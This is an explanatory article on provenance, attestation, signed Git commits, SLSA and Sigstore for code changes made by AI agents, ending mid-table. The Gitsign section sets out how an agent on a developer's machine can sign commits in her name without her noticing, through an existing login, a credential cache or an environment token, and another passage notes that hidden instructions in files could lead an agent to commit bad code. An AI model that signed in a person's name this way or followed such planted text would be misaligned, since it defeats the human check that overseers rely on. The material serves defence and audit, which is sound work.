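# Provenance, attestation and review controls for machine-generated code changes

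## The path of a code change and the question each control answers

Most software reaches its users through a chain of services called the software supply chain. Developers keep source code in a shared repository, where they propose and review changes, and automated systems build the program and publish it for download. Provenance, attestation and review controls protect this chain. Some record where a program came from and how it was made, while others require a person or a tool to examine a change before it takes effect.

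AI agents, systems that edit files, run tools and propose changes with little step-by-step direction, now contribute regularly to these projects. Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on the hosting service GitHub. As of 1 December 2026, 17.8% of them showed a visible sign of an agent. The true share may well be higher, since an agent can work without leaving a sign.

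### A path check that stops working

Suppose a file server should hand out files from the directory `/srv/data` and from nowhere else. Before it opens a file, it runs one test, written in Python:

```python
os.path.commonpath([base, path]) == base
```

Here `base` is `/srv/data` and `path` is the file a user requests. An earlier step has normalised the path, collapsing segments such as `..`. `commonpath` returns the longest run of whole directory names that the two paths share. For `/srv/data/report.txt` that is `/srv/data`, which equals `base`, so the server grants the request. For `/srv/data-old/keys` it is only `/srv`, so the server refuses.

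The line has a fault, however. According to the documentation of Python's *os.path* module, `commonpath` raises an error if one path is absolute (it starts from the root of the file system) and the other is relative. A request for plain `report.txt` therefore crashes the server. A developer gives the bug to an agent, and the agent replaces the test with this one:

```python
path.startswith(base)
```

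The crash is gone. But `startswith` compares text one character at a time, and the text `/srv/data-old/keys` does begin with `/srv/data`.

| Requested path | Original test | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/data/report.txt` | accepts | accepts |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuses |
| `report.txt` | crashes | refuses |
| `/srv/data-old/keys` | refuses | accepts |

The project's existing tests cover the first two rows, so they all pass. Nobody wrote a test for the last row because the old code handled it correctly without anyone having to think about it. Programmers call this a security regression, meaning that a protection that worked before the change no longer works after it. A safe repair would have kept the old comparison and refused relative paths first, with `os.path.isabs(path) and os.path.commonpath([base, path]) == base`.

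Experienced programmers make this mistake too. *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in a reference file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Older versions could expose unintended files whenever the start of a path matched an allowed directory. GitHub scored the flaw 7.3 out of 10, or high severity.

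### From the agent's edit to the user's machine

The agent starts from a copy of the project's repository, which holds the files and their history. Most projects manage their repository with Git, a program that keeps the history as a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of all the files at one moment, with an author's name, a message and a link to the previous commit. An agent follows the same routine as a person, which Git's introductory guide describes: modify some files, mark the modifications that belong together, and commit them.

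Git identifies each commit by a hash, a fixed-length string, normally 40 characters, that it computes from the commit's data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. Each commit contains the hash of its predecessor, so rewriting an old commit also changes the hash of every later one, and other people's copies of the project no longer match.

The change exists only in the agent's workspace until the agent pushes (uploads) it to the shared repository. It goes onto a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub's agent creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes the commits for the developer, and people can follow each step in the logs.

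The next step is a pull request, which is a request to merge the branch into the project's main version. Reviewers see the differences between the two, which for the path check are one line removed and one line added. Usually a continuous integration (CI) service also builds the changed program and runs its tests, following workflows (scripts of instructions) in the repository. These workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default GitHub does not start them automatically when Copilot pushes a change, and it advises people to inspect the change first.

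If the reviewers are satisfied, a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, merges the change into the main branch. Many projects require an approval before merging. Where such a rule applies to a Copilot pull request, GitHub does not count the approval of the developer who requested the work, so a second person has to approve it. In the path-check case, that person sees a plausible one-line fix for a known crash, with every test passing.

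Users usually install a packaged version of a program rather than run the files in its repository. A build service takes a commit, fetches the other packages the program depends on, and turns everything into a package, a file ready to install. The project uploads this file to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and the registry links it to a name and version number. A user types the name, and an installer fetches the file. Often the user never types the name, because the installer fetches the package automatically when another program depends on it.

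Signatures and other records from the earlier stages protect this user only if someone checks them at installation, and AI assistants that install software rarely do. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) prepared modified copies of six research software projects. Some carried signed releases or build records, and some of those came from the wrong issuer. Across 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened any such record before installing in only 9. No model ever ran a verification command, including the most capable, which cost $1.00 a trial. All six projects came from high-performance or quantum computing, so assistants may check ordinary packages more often. Shan concludes that developers should build verification into the program that runs the assistant rather than leave it to the model.

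### Signatures, attestations and provenance

A hash lets a user confirm that two files are identical, but it doesn't show where a file came from, because anyone can compute one. A digital signature links the file to a signer, who keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software produces the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly this file. The check fails if even one byte of the file changes, but it still passes if a thief signs the file with a stolen copy of the private key.

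The meaning of a bare signature depends on convention. A developer who signs the file server's package might mean that she built it or that she considers it fit for release, and the user has to know in advance which. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends a more explicit form, the attestation, which is a signed statement that programs can read. Its "subject" identifies a piece of software, usually by its hash, and its "predicate" holds the claim about that software. The signature establishes only whose key signed the claim, so a valid attestation can still be false if the signer was mistaken, lied, or lost control of the key.

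Provenance is a record of where software came from and how it was produced, often in the form of an attestation. To provide build provenance for the file server's package, a build service might sign a statement whose subject is the package's hash and whose predicate lists the service's name, the workflow it ran and the commit it started from. Source provenance describes the commit itself. In SLSA's *Source* requirements, it covers who contributed to a revision, when and where the revision was created, what process the contributors used, and which revisions preceded it.

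Provenance protects users only if it is checked against the expected source and build service. The user, or preferably the user's installer, has to check that the file server came from the right repository and was built by the right service. An attacker who builds a doctored copy from another repository can obtain genuine provenance for it, but the installer should still reject the package because the repository is wrong.

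### SLSA and its two tracks

The terms above come largely from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), a specification that contributors from across the industry maintain within the Open Source Security Foundation. It aims to let people assume that the review and testing of the source code still hold for the program they download. Without such protection, an attacker can insert code between the reviewed source and the download, so that users run code the reviewers never saw.

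SLSA has a separate track for each part of the supply chain, and each track has increasingly strict levels. The Source track covers how people write, review and store source code. The Build track covers how source code is turned into a package. The first draft of the specification included both, but version 1.0 dropped the source requirements to concentrate on builds. SLSA (2025) restored them in version 1.2, released in November of that year. Tracks for the build environment and for dependencies are still in development.

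According to the specification, a SLSA level does not show whether the developers followed secure coding practices, and it offers little protection against a producer who intends to publish malicious software. It also applies to one package at a time, so a highly rated program can depend on packages with no rating. The first limit matters most for the path check, because a project could meet every requirement in both tracks and still ship the `startswith` line.

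### Who, how, altered, safe

People often say that a signed or attested change is "verified", and the word blurs four separate questions.

| Question | Controls that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Who submitted the change? | Signed commits, Sigstore signatures, AI-authorship labels |
| What process did it go through? | Required human review, source and build provenance, trusted publishing |
| Did anyone alter it afterwards? | Hashes, signatures, build provenance |
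| Is it safe? | Reviewers' reading of the code, analysis of what the patch alters, AI reviewers, tests |

Sigstore is a public service that ties a signature to a login, so developers don't have to protect a signing key for years. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts uploads from a named CI workflow, which uses a short-lived token instead of a stored password. AI-authorship labels are lines in a commit message that disclose an AI system's role in the work, and they depend on the honesty of whoever writes the message.

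"Who" in the first question means an account or a key. SLSA allows pseudonyms, and a developer who commits an agent's code under her own name can legitimately sign it. Knowing the identity also does little on its own to show that a change is safe. In one of SLSA's example cases, a contractor with legitimate access to the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. The account was genuine, but the project lacked a process such as second-person review, which SLSA notes could have caught the change.

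Human review belongs in two rows of the table. A hosting platform can record that a second person approved a change and refuse to merge without that approval, but it cannot record whether that person understood the code. The approval is evidence that the process was followed. Any assurance of safety comes from the reviewer's reading of the code, which may have taken ten seconds or an hour.

The third question covers only what happens after signing, because a signature cannot protect a file before then. In the attack on Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools, the attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage area from which users downloaded directly. According to SLSA, provenance would have helped by showing that the file did not come from the expected repository and build. Such a control would not detect the flaw in the path-check patch, because the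 flaw was already in the code when the build service signed the package.

A careful project could answer the first three questions fully and correctly for that patch, even though the server still exposes the keys. The agent's account submitted the patch, a second person approved it after the tests passed, and nobody has changed it since.

### An honest mistake, an impersonated author and a tampered build

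The same `startswith` test could reach users in other ways. An attacker who wants the files in `/srv/data-old` might write the same line as the agent and submit it under a trusted maintainer's name. In a similar attack on the programming language PHP in 2021, attackers placed two malicious commits on the project's Git server under the names of two of its developers. Identity and access controls are the natural defence. If the project requires signatures and the attacker lacks the maintainer's key, the project can reject the forgery before anyone has to judge the code. Reviewers could also catch it by reading the code, since the bad line is visible in the repository.

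A tampered build leaves no such line in the source. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* classes any way of adding behaviour to a package without changing its source code as a build threat. The best-known case is SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, where attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. In the file server example, the repository would still contain the safe `commonpath` test, but the build machine would replace it with `startswith` when making the package, so reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source. Protection has to come from the build platform, or from a second, independent platform that repeats the build. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give an identical file, a mismatch between the two packages reveals the tampering.

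That comparison doesn't catch the agent's honest mistake, because both platforms build the line that the maintainers merged. The identity checks pass as well. To catch the flaw, someone has to check what the server does with `/srv/data-old/keys`, either by reading the new test closely or by running the old and new versions on the same paths.

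## What a signed Git commit proves

Git copies the name and email address from a developer's settings into each commit without checking them, so anyone can commit under somebody else's name. A signature ties the commit to a private key. How much that proves depends on what the signature covers and how the person checking it knows whose key it is.

### Inside a commit

A commit is a short piece of text. For the path-check patch it might look like this, with the hashes and the signature shortened:

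```
tree 8f3c1a...
parent 51ad07...
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.org> 1796032800 +0000
committer Dana Reyes <dana@example.org> 1796032800 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 U1NIU0lH...
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Fix crash on relative paths
```

The `tree` line holds a hash of all the project's files, and the `parent` line holds the hash of the previous commit. A commit that merges two branches has two parents. The author wrote the change and the committer created this commit from it, though they are usually the same person. The long number is the date in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 30 November 2026. The message follows the blank line.

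When a developer runs `git commit -S`, Git assembles the commit, passes its text to a separate signing program, and adds the program's output to the commit as the `gpgsig` line. The signature therefore covers everything else in the commit: the tree, the parents, the author's and committer's names and dates, and the message. Git computes the commit's hash last, from the complete text including the signature. To verify the commit, Git removes the `gpgsig` line and checks the signature against the remaining text.

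### One signature for the whole history

The signed text includes the tree hash but no source code. *What does a PGP signature on a git commit prove?*, a post on the Linux kernel developers' blog site, explains how the signature still protects the files, using a version of Linux that Linus Torvalds signed in July 2020. The tree hash is the hash of a list that gives a hash for each file and folder at the top level of the project. A folder's hash is in turn the hash of another list. Changing any file therefore changes every list above it and the hash in the `tree` line, so the signature no longer matches.

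The `parent` line extends the protection to earlier commits, since each commit's hash depends on its predecessor's. A valid signature on the latest commit of a branch therefore confirms that the entire history is the one the signer had. It doesn't mean that the signer vouches for that history. If someone had already added a commit under a false name, the commit would still carry that name and the later signature would still be valid.

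All of this relies on the hash function, and most repositories still use an old one, SHA-1. In 2017 researchers produced a SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash, using roughly 9 billion billion operations. An attacker might prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get a maintainer to sign a commit containing the harmless one, and later serve the harmful one. The signature would still verify. But the attacker has to craft both files in advance, since a collision attack cannot match a file that somebody else has already written.

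Git has protections against the known attacks on SHA-1, but its developers expect researchers to find more. They plan to make SHA-256, a stronger hash function, the default for new repositories in Git 3.0. Git has supported SHA-256 repositories since 2020, but according to the Linux news site LWN, it lacks a way to move commits between repositories that use different hash functions. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon* reports that in September 2026 SHA-1 was still the default and GitHub still did not support SHA-256 repositories, so for most projects a signature is no more secure than SHA-1.

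*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) showed that someone without the signing key can copy a signed commit so that the copy has a different hash but still has a valid signature. The files, names, dates and message stay the same, and GitHub marked both commits as Verified. This works because a commit's hash depends on the bytes of its signature, and the same signature can often be written in more than one valid form. Moving to SHA-256 will not prevent it. Nobody can change the content this way, and a user who asks for a commit by its full original hash still gets the original. However, a security team that blocks a malicious commit by its hash would miss the copy.

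iter.ca's *Malleating Git commit signatures*, a reply to Ginesin, calls even that case far-fetched, because a team that has to block one commit from a trusted signer should worry about the signer's next one too. That seems right for most projects, but it is little comfort to a team whose tools do block by hash. The Hacker News (2026) reported that neither Git nor any hosting platform had addressed the problem when the paper appeared in July.

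### Whose key is it?

Checking a signature against a public key is easy. Knowing who owns the key is harder, and Git's three signing methods handle it differently.

With GPG, the oldest of Git's signing methods, each person keeps a collection of other people's public keys and decides which to trust. The sample output in Git's manual shows a "Good signature" followed by the warning "There is no indication that the signature belongs to the owner." The signature matches the key, but nobody the user trusts has confirmed whose key it is.

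Many developers already use SSH keys to log in to servers, and Git has accepted them for signing since 2021. To verify SSH signatures on her own computer, a developer keeps a file that lists which key belongs to which person. Scott Chacon of GitButler, a co-founder of GitHub, wrote that he did not know how anyone was meant to share such a file except in very small, very technical teams. Unlike GPG keys, SSH keys also cannot carry an expiry date or be revoked by their owners.

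S/MIME is mostly for larger organisations. The organisation issues each employee a certificate that links a name or address to a key, and the verifier accepts it if it leads back to an authority on the verifier's list. (Sigstore, the subject of the next section, also relies on certificates but makes them very short-lived.)

Most people rely on their hosting platform to match keys to email addresses. GitHub started doing this in April 2016, when its *GPG signature verification* announced badges for signed commits. For GPG and SSH, the developer uploads her public key to her account. The platform has already confirmed her email address, so it can connect the address to the key. Readers don't have to collect keys themselves, but they depend on the platform's accounts and checks.

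### What the Verified badge covers

GitHub and GitLab both base the verification badge on the committer's identity. According to Chacon, GitHub looks for the key on the account that matches the committer's email address. GitLab's *Signed commits* states that signing verifies only the committer's identity. A developer can therefore name a colleague as the author, sign the commit with her own key and still get a badge.

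GitHub's vigilant mode, which a user has to switch on, is a partial remedy. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, if the colleague had enabled it, the forged commit above would show as "Partially verified" and unsigned commits under the colleague's name would show as "Unverified". Without vigilant mode, an unsigned commit has no badge. Readers can infer little from a missing badge, since most commits are unsigned. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) found that only about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories were verified.

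GitLab and GitHub differ in how they treat a signed commit after verifying it. If a committer's email address is no longer confirmed on the signer's account, GitLab adds a warning to the badge. GitHub checks the signature once, when the commit arrives, and keeps the result permanently. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) presents this as a benefit, because old commits no longer lose their badges when someone changes keys or leaves. The drawback is that commits a thief pushed with a stolen key stay Verified even after the owner revokes the key, so an investigator has to compare GitHub's verification times with the date of the theft.

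A badge can also be wrong because of a bug in the platform. A flaw in GitLab let an attacker add details, such as another author, to a signed commit, which still kept its badge. A separate flaw in GitHub allowed Verified commits under any author's name.

The signature often belongs to the hosting platform rather than the developer. When a user edits a file in the browser or presses the merge button, GitHub creates the commit and signs it with its own key, listing the user as author and itself as committer. The signature shows that GitHub made the commit, but the reader has to trust GitHub that the named user was logged in and asked for it. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, analysed 5.9 billion public commits and found that two platform keys accounted for 95.9% of all pairings between an author and a signing key. Sharma and Kancherla point out that an attacker who controlled the platform's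 server could alter a browser edit, and the commit would still show as Verified.

Merging can discard a developer's signature too. The signature covers the `parent` line, so it fails as soon as someone gives the commit a new parent. On GitHub the outcome depends on the merge button's setting:

| Method | What enters the main branch | The developer's signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | The original commits and a new commit that joins the branches | Remain valid |
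| Squash | One new commit with all the changes combined | Gone; GitHub signs the new commit |
| Rebase | A rewritten copy of each commit | Gone; GitHub leaves the copies unsigned |

GitHub says it does not sign rebased copies because it did not truly create them and has no access to the developer's key. A developer who wants them signed can rebase on her own computer and push the result.

### What a valid signature leaves open

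For the path-check patch, a valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the key signed this exact version, `startswith` line included.

A signed commit doesn't prove that the key's owner wrote the code in it, or even saw it. *The use or uselessness of signed commits* (Houwing) describes how malware on a developer's computer could change a file after she selects it for the commit and before Git signs. She probably wouldn't notice, because few Git programs display what the user is about to sign. A script or an agent can also sign commits without human involvement, using any key that is unlocked on the machine.

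The signature also doesn't prove that a commit's dates are accurate. Git takes them from the committer's computer, where anyone can set them to the past or the future, and the signature covers whatever dates are there. GitHub's record of when it verified the commit is better evidence, but it shows only that the commit existed by then. The signature can't show that anyone reviewed the change, because the developer normally signs before the review begins. Neither signing nor verifying a commit examines what the code does.

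A `Signed-off-by` line is ordinary text at the end of a commit message that anyone can type, though people often confuse it with a signature. In many projects it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the submitter has the right to contribute the code. `git commit -s` adds this line, while `git commit -S` signs the commit. Houwing's article has a step labelled "commit & sign" that uses the lowercase `-s` and so produces no signature.

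### Three ways for an agent to sign

An agent's commits can carry the signature of the developer, the agent's service, or the hosting platform. The choice of signer matters most when an investigator is trying to find where a flaw came from.

| Whose key signs | Does the signature reveal an agent? | Where an investigator looks next |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | No | Logs on the developer's computer, if any exist |
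| The agent service's | Yes | The service's session logs |
| The hosting platform's | Only if the agent has its own account or app | The platform's records of who made the request |

An agent on a developer's own computer normally uses her Git settings, including her signing key if she has set one up. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) describes this for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, which commits under the user's identity by default. To tell the agent's commits apart, Tietze changed the settings so that the author became "Codex", with an OpenAI email address. This label helps a reader who trusts the developer, but it is only text, and Codex still has no key of its own. If the committer line also has OpenAI's address and Git signs with the developer's key, GitHub will presumably show "Unverified", because the key and the address belong to different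 accounts.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a separate identity. *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (GitHub, 2026) reports that the agent has signed every commit since April 2026. Before then, it could not work in repositories that required signed commits. Copilot is listed as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (GitHub, 2026) adds that each commit message now includes a permanent link to the full session logs. Someone investigating the path-check patch could learn who requested it and perhaps why the agent replaced `commonpath`.

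Cursor, which makes a code editor and cloud agents, signs every cloud-agent commit with its own key. The key sits in a hardware security module, a device designed to sign without releasing the key. A verification badge on GitHub and GitLab lets a team confirm that the commit came from Cursor. Cursor's *Security overview* says that the company keeps the transcript of each session indefinitely by default, though customers can delete it. It deletes snapshots of the agent's machine after 90 days of inactivity, so someone investigating a commit a year later may have only the transcript.

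The name of the person behind an agent's commit can be wrong. A 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, describes a known bug in which the model copies somebody else's co-author line from the project's history. Cursor's software does not overwrite an existing line. The signature covers the commit message, so it protects the name from alteration even when the name is wrong.

In the third arrangement, the agent sends its changes to the platform while logged in as a registered app, and the platform creates and signs the commit. GitHub signs commits for bots only if the request contains no custom author, committer or signature information, which prevents the app from choosing a false name. Claude Code's add-on for GitHub workflows leaves commits unsigned by default but offers this arrangement as an option. The signature links the commit to the app, but an investigator needs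 the workflow or platform records to find the person who set the app to work.

Any signing key is safer if the agent cannot read it. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* says that in the company's cloud sessions, Git credentials and signing keys stay outside the agent's sandbox (its isolated workspace). The agent's requests pass through a proxy, an intermediate server that holds the real GitHub login. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, this proxy lets the agent push only to its current branch. Hostile instructions hidden in a file could not make such an agent hand over a key, but they could still lead it to commit bad code.

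Support for signing is uneven. In 2026 a user reported on OpenAI's forum that the company's web-based agent created a branch in repositories that require signed commits but never published its commit to that branch (*Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits*).

### Should a project require signatures?

GitHub and GitLab can both reject unsigned commits, and some organisations require signatures. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Signed Commits Enforcement* requires them on all protected branches. *Security Best Practices*, in the public handbook of the software company PostHog, requires them in all the company's repositories. PostHog's reason is that anyone can forge the author field.

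Such forgeries occurred in the PHP attack of 2021 and again in a commit dated January 2026, which ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines. The unsigned commit carried the name and email address of the chief executive of Vercel, a web-hosting company, and its message imitated a routine bug fix, down to a fake pull request number. The Hacker News says that missing signatures also revealed the malicious commits in the 2026 hijacking of trivy-action, a widely used component for CI workflows, because the attackers could not validly sign them. Signatures also help within a team because, as the kernel blog post notes, one developer can otherwise make a commit look like another's.

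Houwing thinks GitHub's "Verified" badge has little value. GitHub can already identify who pushed a commit, because that person had to log in, often with a second factor. Signing gives every developer another secret to protect, and Houwing has seen many people store theirs without a passphrase. An impostor can also imitate octocat by registering an account called "0ctocat", with a zero, and earn a genuine badge. Houwing compares the badge to the security symbol that browsers used to display beside web addresses, which stopped meaning much once phishing sites had certificates too. On this view, "Unverified" is the useful signal. Chacon recalls that GitHub was never very worried about false names, since nobody can push to a repository without access.

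These objections are convincing when an attacker has taken over an account, because the attacker can edit a file in the browser and GitHub will sign the resulting commit. They are weaker when the attacker can only put someone else's name on a commit. A login shows who uploaded the commit, which may not be the person named in it. The signature is also copied with the repository, while the login record stays with GitHub.

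Requiring signed commits mainly protects against impersonation, and it works better if the project keeps its own list of maintainers' keys than if it accepts any Verified badge. Maintaining that list takes effort, which a small project may reasonably decide to spend on reviewing code instead. Copilot and Cursor now sign everything their cloud agents commit, so requiring signatures doesn't ensure that a human is involved. A project that wants a person to look at each change has to require that separately.

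## How Sigstore signs without long-lived keys

A developer with a long-lived signing key has to protect it for years. If a thief copies it, she has to replace it and, as Sigstore's documentation points out, convince users that the new key is hers and not an attacker's. Many developers never start signing, and signatures help only if users check them.

*Sigstore* (Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias, 2022), the project's founding paper, proposed a way to avoid most of the problems with long-lived keys. A developer signs with a key that exists for a few minutes and proves who she is by logging in to an existing account. Sigstore's developers call this "keyless" signing, although it uses a temporary key. A public log records the signature so that people can check it after the key is gone. Sigstore had more than 2.2 million signatures by 2022.

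### One signature, step by step

Suppose Dana Reyes, the file server's maintainer, signs a release with Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool.

1. Cosign generates a key pair in memory. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key never reaches the disk or Sigstore's servers.
2. Dana logs in through her browser with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Cosign receives an OIDC token, a short signed statement of her identity. (OIDC, or OpenID Connect, is the protocol behind many "Log in with Google" buttons.) The token holds her email address, an issuer, an expiry time and an "audience" field that restricts it to Sigstore. In Chainguard's *Life of a Sigstore Signature*, the example token lasts one minute, and a thief could use it only to get Sigstore certificates.
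3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the token's subject field with the new private key. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains that Fulcio downloads the issuer's keys to check the token, then uses Cosign's signature to confirm that the sender holds the private key.
4. Fulcio creates a certificate that links Dana's address and the issuer to the public key. It first submits a draft to a public certificate log, which returns a signed promise to include it, and Fulcio puts that promise in the finished certificate. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
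5. Cosign signs the package's hash and uploads the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.
6. Cosign discards the private key.

Sigstore uses Fulcio even though the token already identifies Dana. It considered publishing the tokens themselves but decided against it, because raw tokens would let strangers track a person for years, even through name changes, and every verifier would have to deal directly with the login providers' signing keys.

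The 10-minute limit replaces revocation. A traditional certificate can last for years, so its authority needs a way to cancel it if someone steals the key. A Fulcio certificate expires within minutes, and signatures made after that don't count. But a user who installs the package two years from now will also see an expired certificate, so she needs Rekor's timestamp as evidence that Dana signed before it expired.

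### Checking the signature later

The user starts with the package, the signature, the certificate and the evidence from the logs. Her software then makes these checks:

1. It obtains Sigstore's own public keys through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing keys and replacing them after a compromise. Five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys.
2. It confirms that Fulcio signed the certificate and that the certificate log promised to include it.
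3. It compares the identity and issuer in the certificate with the ones the user expects.
4. It checks the signature against the package's hash, using the public key in the certificate.
5. It confirms that the timestamp falls within the certificate's 10 minutes.
6. It checks a proof that the signature is in Rekor.

The last check has to work without downloading the whole log, and for that Rekor relies on a Merkle tree.

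### A proof of 960 bytes

In a Merkle tree, the log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. This is the root, and Rekor signs it. With eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
          h0-3              h4-7
      h0-1    h2-3      h4-5    h6-7
     h0  h1  h2  h3    h4  h5  h6  h7
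```

Suppose Dana's signature is entry 5. The user's software can compute `h5` from the entry itself. Rekor supplies three more hashes, `h4`, `h6-7` and `h0-3`, and the software works its way up:

```
h4-5 = H(h4, h5)
h4-7 = H(h4-5, h6-7)
root = H(h0-3, h4-7)
```

If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find different inputs that produce the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

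The proof contains one hash for each level below the root. For a log of eight (2^3) entries, that is three hashes, and for a log of 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, it is 30. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 gigabytes. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by 32 bytes.

Rekor has two versions. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the second, a redesign that is cheaper to run. Version 2 returns the inclusion proof when a client uploads an entry, so the client can store the proof beside the package, and a separate service supplies the timestamp. Sigstore intended to make version 2 the default, but according to its later post, the public service will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future" and projects can opt in to version 2. NVIDIA has done so for its AICR software, according to its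 *Rekor v2 Signing*.

Sigstore's reason is that version 2 requires changes to client programs, as will the move to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers), and the project would rather not disrupt users twice. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes some of the preparation. Most of Sigstore had ECDSA hard-coded as its only signature algorithm, and the security firm has made the algorithm configurable.

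### What monitors add

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to one particular tree, but a dishonest operator could keep two trees and show one to the user and the other to everyone else. *Speranza* (2023), a proposal for more private signing, describes transparency logs as suited to "trust-but-verify" settings, where a central operator can change the log and outsiders need a way to detect such changes.

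Rekor's consistency monitors keep a record of earlier roots, check that each new tree still contains all the old entries, and compare roots with one another to find out whether the operator is showing everyone the same log. Sigstore also plans for Rekor v2 to have witnesses, which are outside parties that check the log's growth and sign its roots.

Identity monitors look for misuse of a name. If someone steals Dana's Google login and signs a doctored file server, careful verifiers will accept the signature only if it appears in the log, where Dana's monitor can find it. But she would learn of the theft only after the attacker had signed the package, and perhaps after some users had installed it.

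Fulcio doesn't monitor its own log for false certificates. Sigstore leaves that to the people whose identities could be misused, and offers them a free tool, rekor-monitor. Few people seem to think about monitoring, though. For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners and heard very little about it.

### A valid signature from a stranger

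Anyone with a Google account can get a Fulcio certificate. An attacker could replace the file server package with a harmful one, sign it as `mallory@example.net`, and pass every check except the comparison of identities. The user therefore has to name the signer she expects:

```
cosign verify-blob --bundle fileserver.sigstore.json \
  --certificate-identity dana@example.org \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer https://accounts.google.com \
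  fileserver.tar.gz
```

The issuer matters because Fulcio relies on the login provider to identify who logged in. Fulcio accepts tokens only from providers on its list, but a careless or compromised provider on that list could issue a token for Dana's address to someone else. A user who names Google as the expected issuer rejects signatures that depend on any other provider. The user also has to get the right identity from somewhere other than the download, since an attacker who replaces the package can replace the instructions next to it.

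According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a successful check proves only that someone logged in to Sigstore with that identity at that time and made the signature. The check doesn't prove that this person should have had access to the account or was entitled to sign this package, or that the package is any good.

The signer can be an automated workflow. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* describes how a CI workflow on GitHub can request its own token, if its settings allow it, without anyone logging in through a browser.

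| | Dana | A release workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `dana@example.org` | `https://github.com/example/fileserver/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main` |
| Issuer | `https://accounts.google.com` | `https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com` |
| Also in the certificate | Nothing about the code | Repository, commit hash, triggering event |
| Who can sign | Anyone with access to her account | Anyone who can change or misuse the workflow |

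Build services use a workflow's identity to sign statements about their builds. This identity is more useful for tracing a package to its source than for finding a responsible person. The details that Fulcio requires from GitHub identify the workflow and the commit, but they don't include the name of whoever wrote or approved the code.

### Gitsign and the logged-in agent

Gitsign applies the same method to Git commits. Dana sets it as Git's signing program, and when she commits, her browser opens so she can log in. Gitsign then obtains a certificate, signs the commit, and records the commit's checksum and the certificate in Rekor.

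GitHub marks commits signed with gitsign as "Unverified". According to Sigstore's *Gitsign* readme, this is because GitHub doesn't trust Sigstore's certificate authority, and because GitHub's ordinary certificate check fails once the signing certificate's 10-minute lifetime ends. A team that uses gitsign therefore has to verify the signatures itself.

`gitsign verify` requires the expected identity and issuer, while `git verify-commit` confirms only that the signature is valid and appears in Rekor. The readme therefore warns against using the second command, but the quick-start guide on Sigstore's documentation site uses it. releasealert.dev's *sigstore/gitsign* also lists bugs in the verifier. Before version 0.15.0, a signature without a certificate could crash gitsign and make `git verify-commit` appear to succeed. Before version 0.16.0, a malformed commit with two `tree` lines could pass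 verification based on one set of files while Git used the other.

A login for every signature sounds like a way to keep a human involved, but an agent on Dana's computer can often get past it without her:

- If Dana is already signed in to Google and has told gitsign to use it, the browser usually goes straight to the success page. The tab can even close itself a few seconds later.
- Gitsign has an optional credential cache that keeps the key and certificate in memory for their full 10 minutes. An agent that can reach the cache can sign as many commits as it likes in that time.
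- Gitsign uses a token it finds in the environment. Red Hat's *Signing git commits*, a training exercise, tells students to clear a leftover token first for this reason.

In each case the certificate names Dana, just as a commit signed with her stored key would. Gitsign reduces the damage from a leak, because a stolen key becomes useless within minutes. It also gives Dana a public, dated list of everything signed in her name, but her commits and the agent's look the same in that list.

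It is better to run the agent in a CI service and have it sign with the workflow's identity. Gitsign accepts tokens from GitHub Actions and Buildkite, among others. In Buildkite's example, the verifier specifies the company's pipeline as the expected identity, which distinguishes the commit from one signed by a developer, although GitHub still shows the commit as unverified.

### Dependence on logins and on Sigstore

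Sigstore removes the long-lived key from the developer's computer and puts more weight on login providers and shared services. Its threat model sets out what an attacker gains from each of them:

| The attacker controls | The attacker can | Detection and recovery |
|---|---|---|
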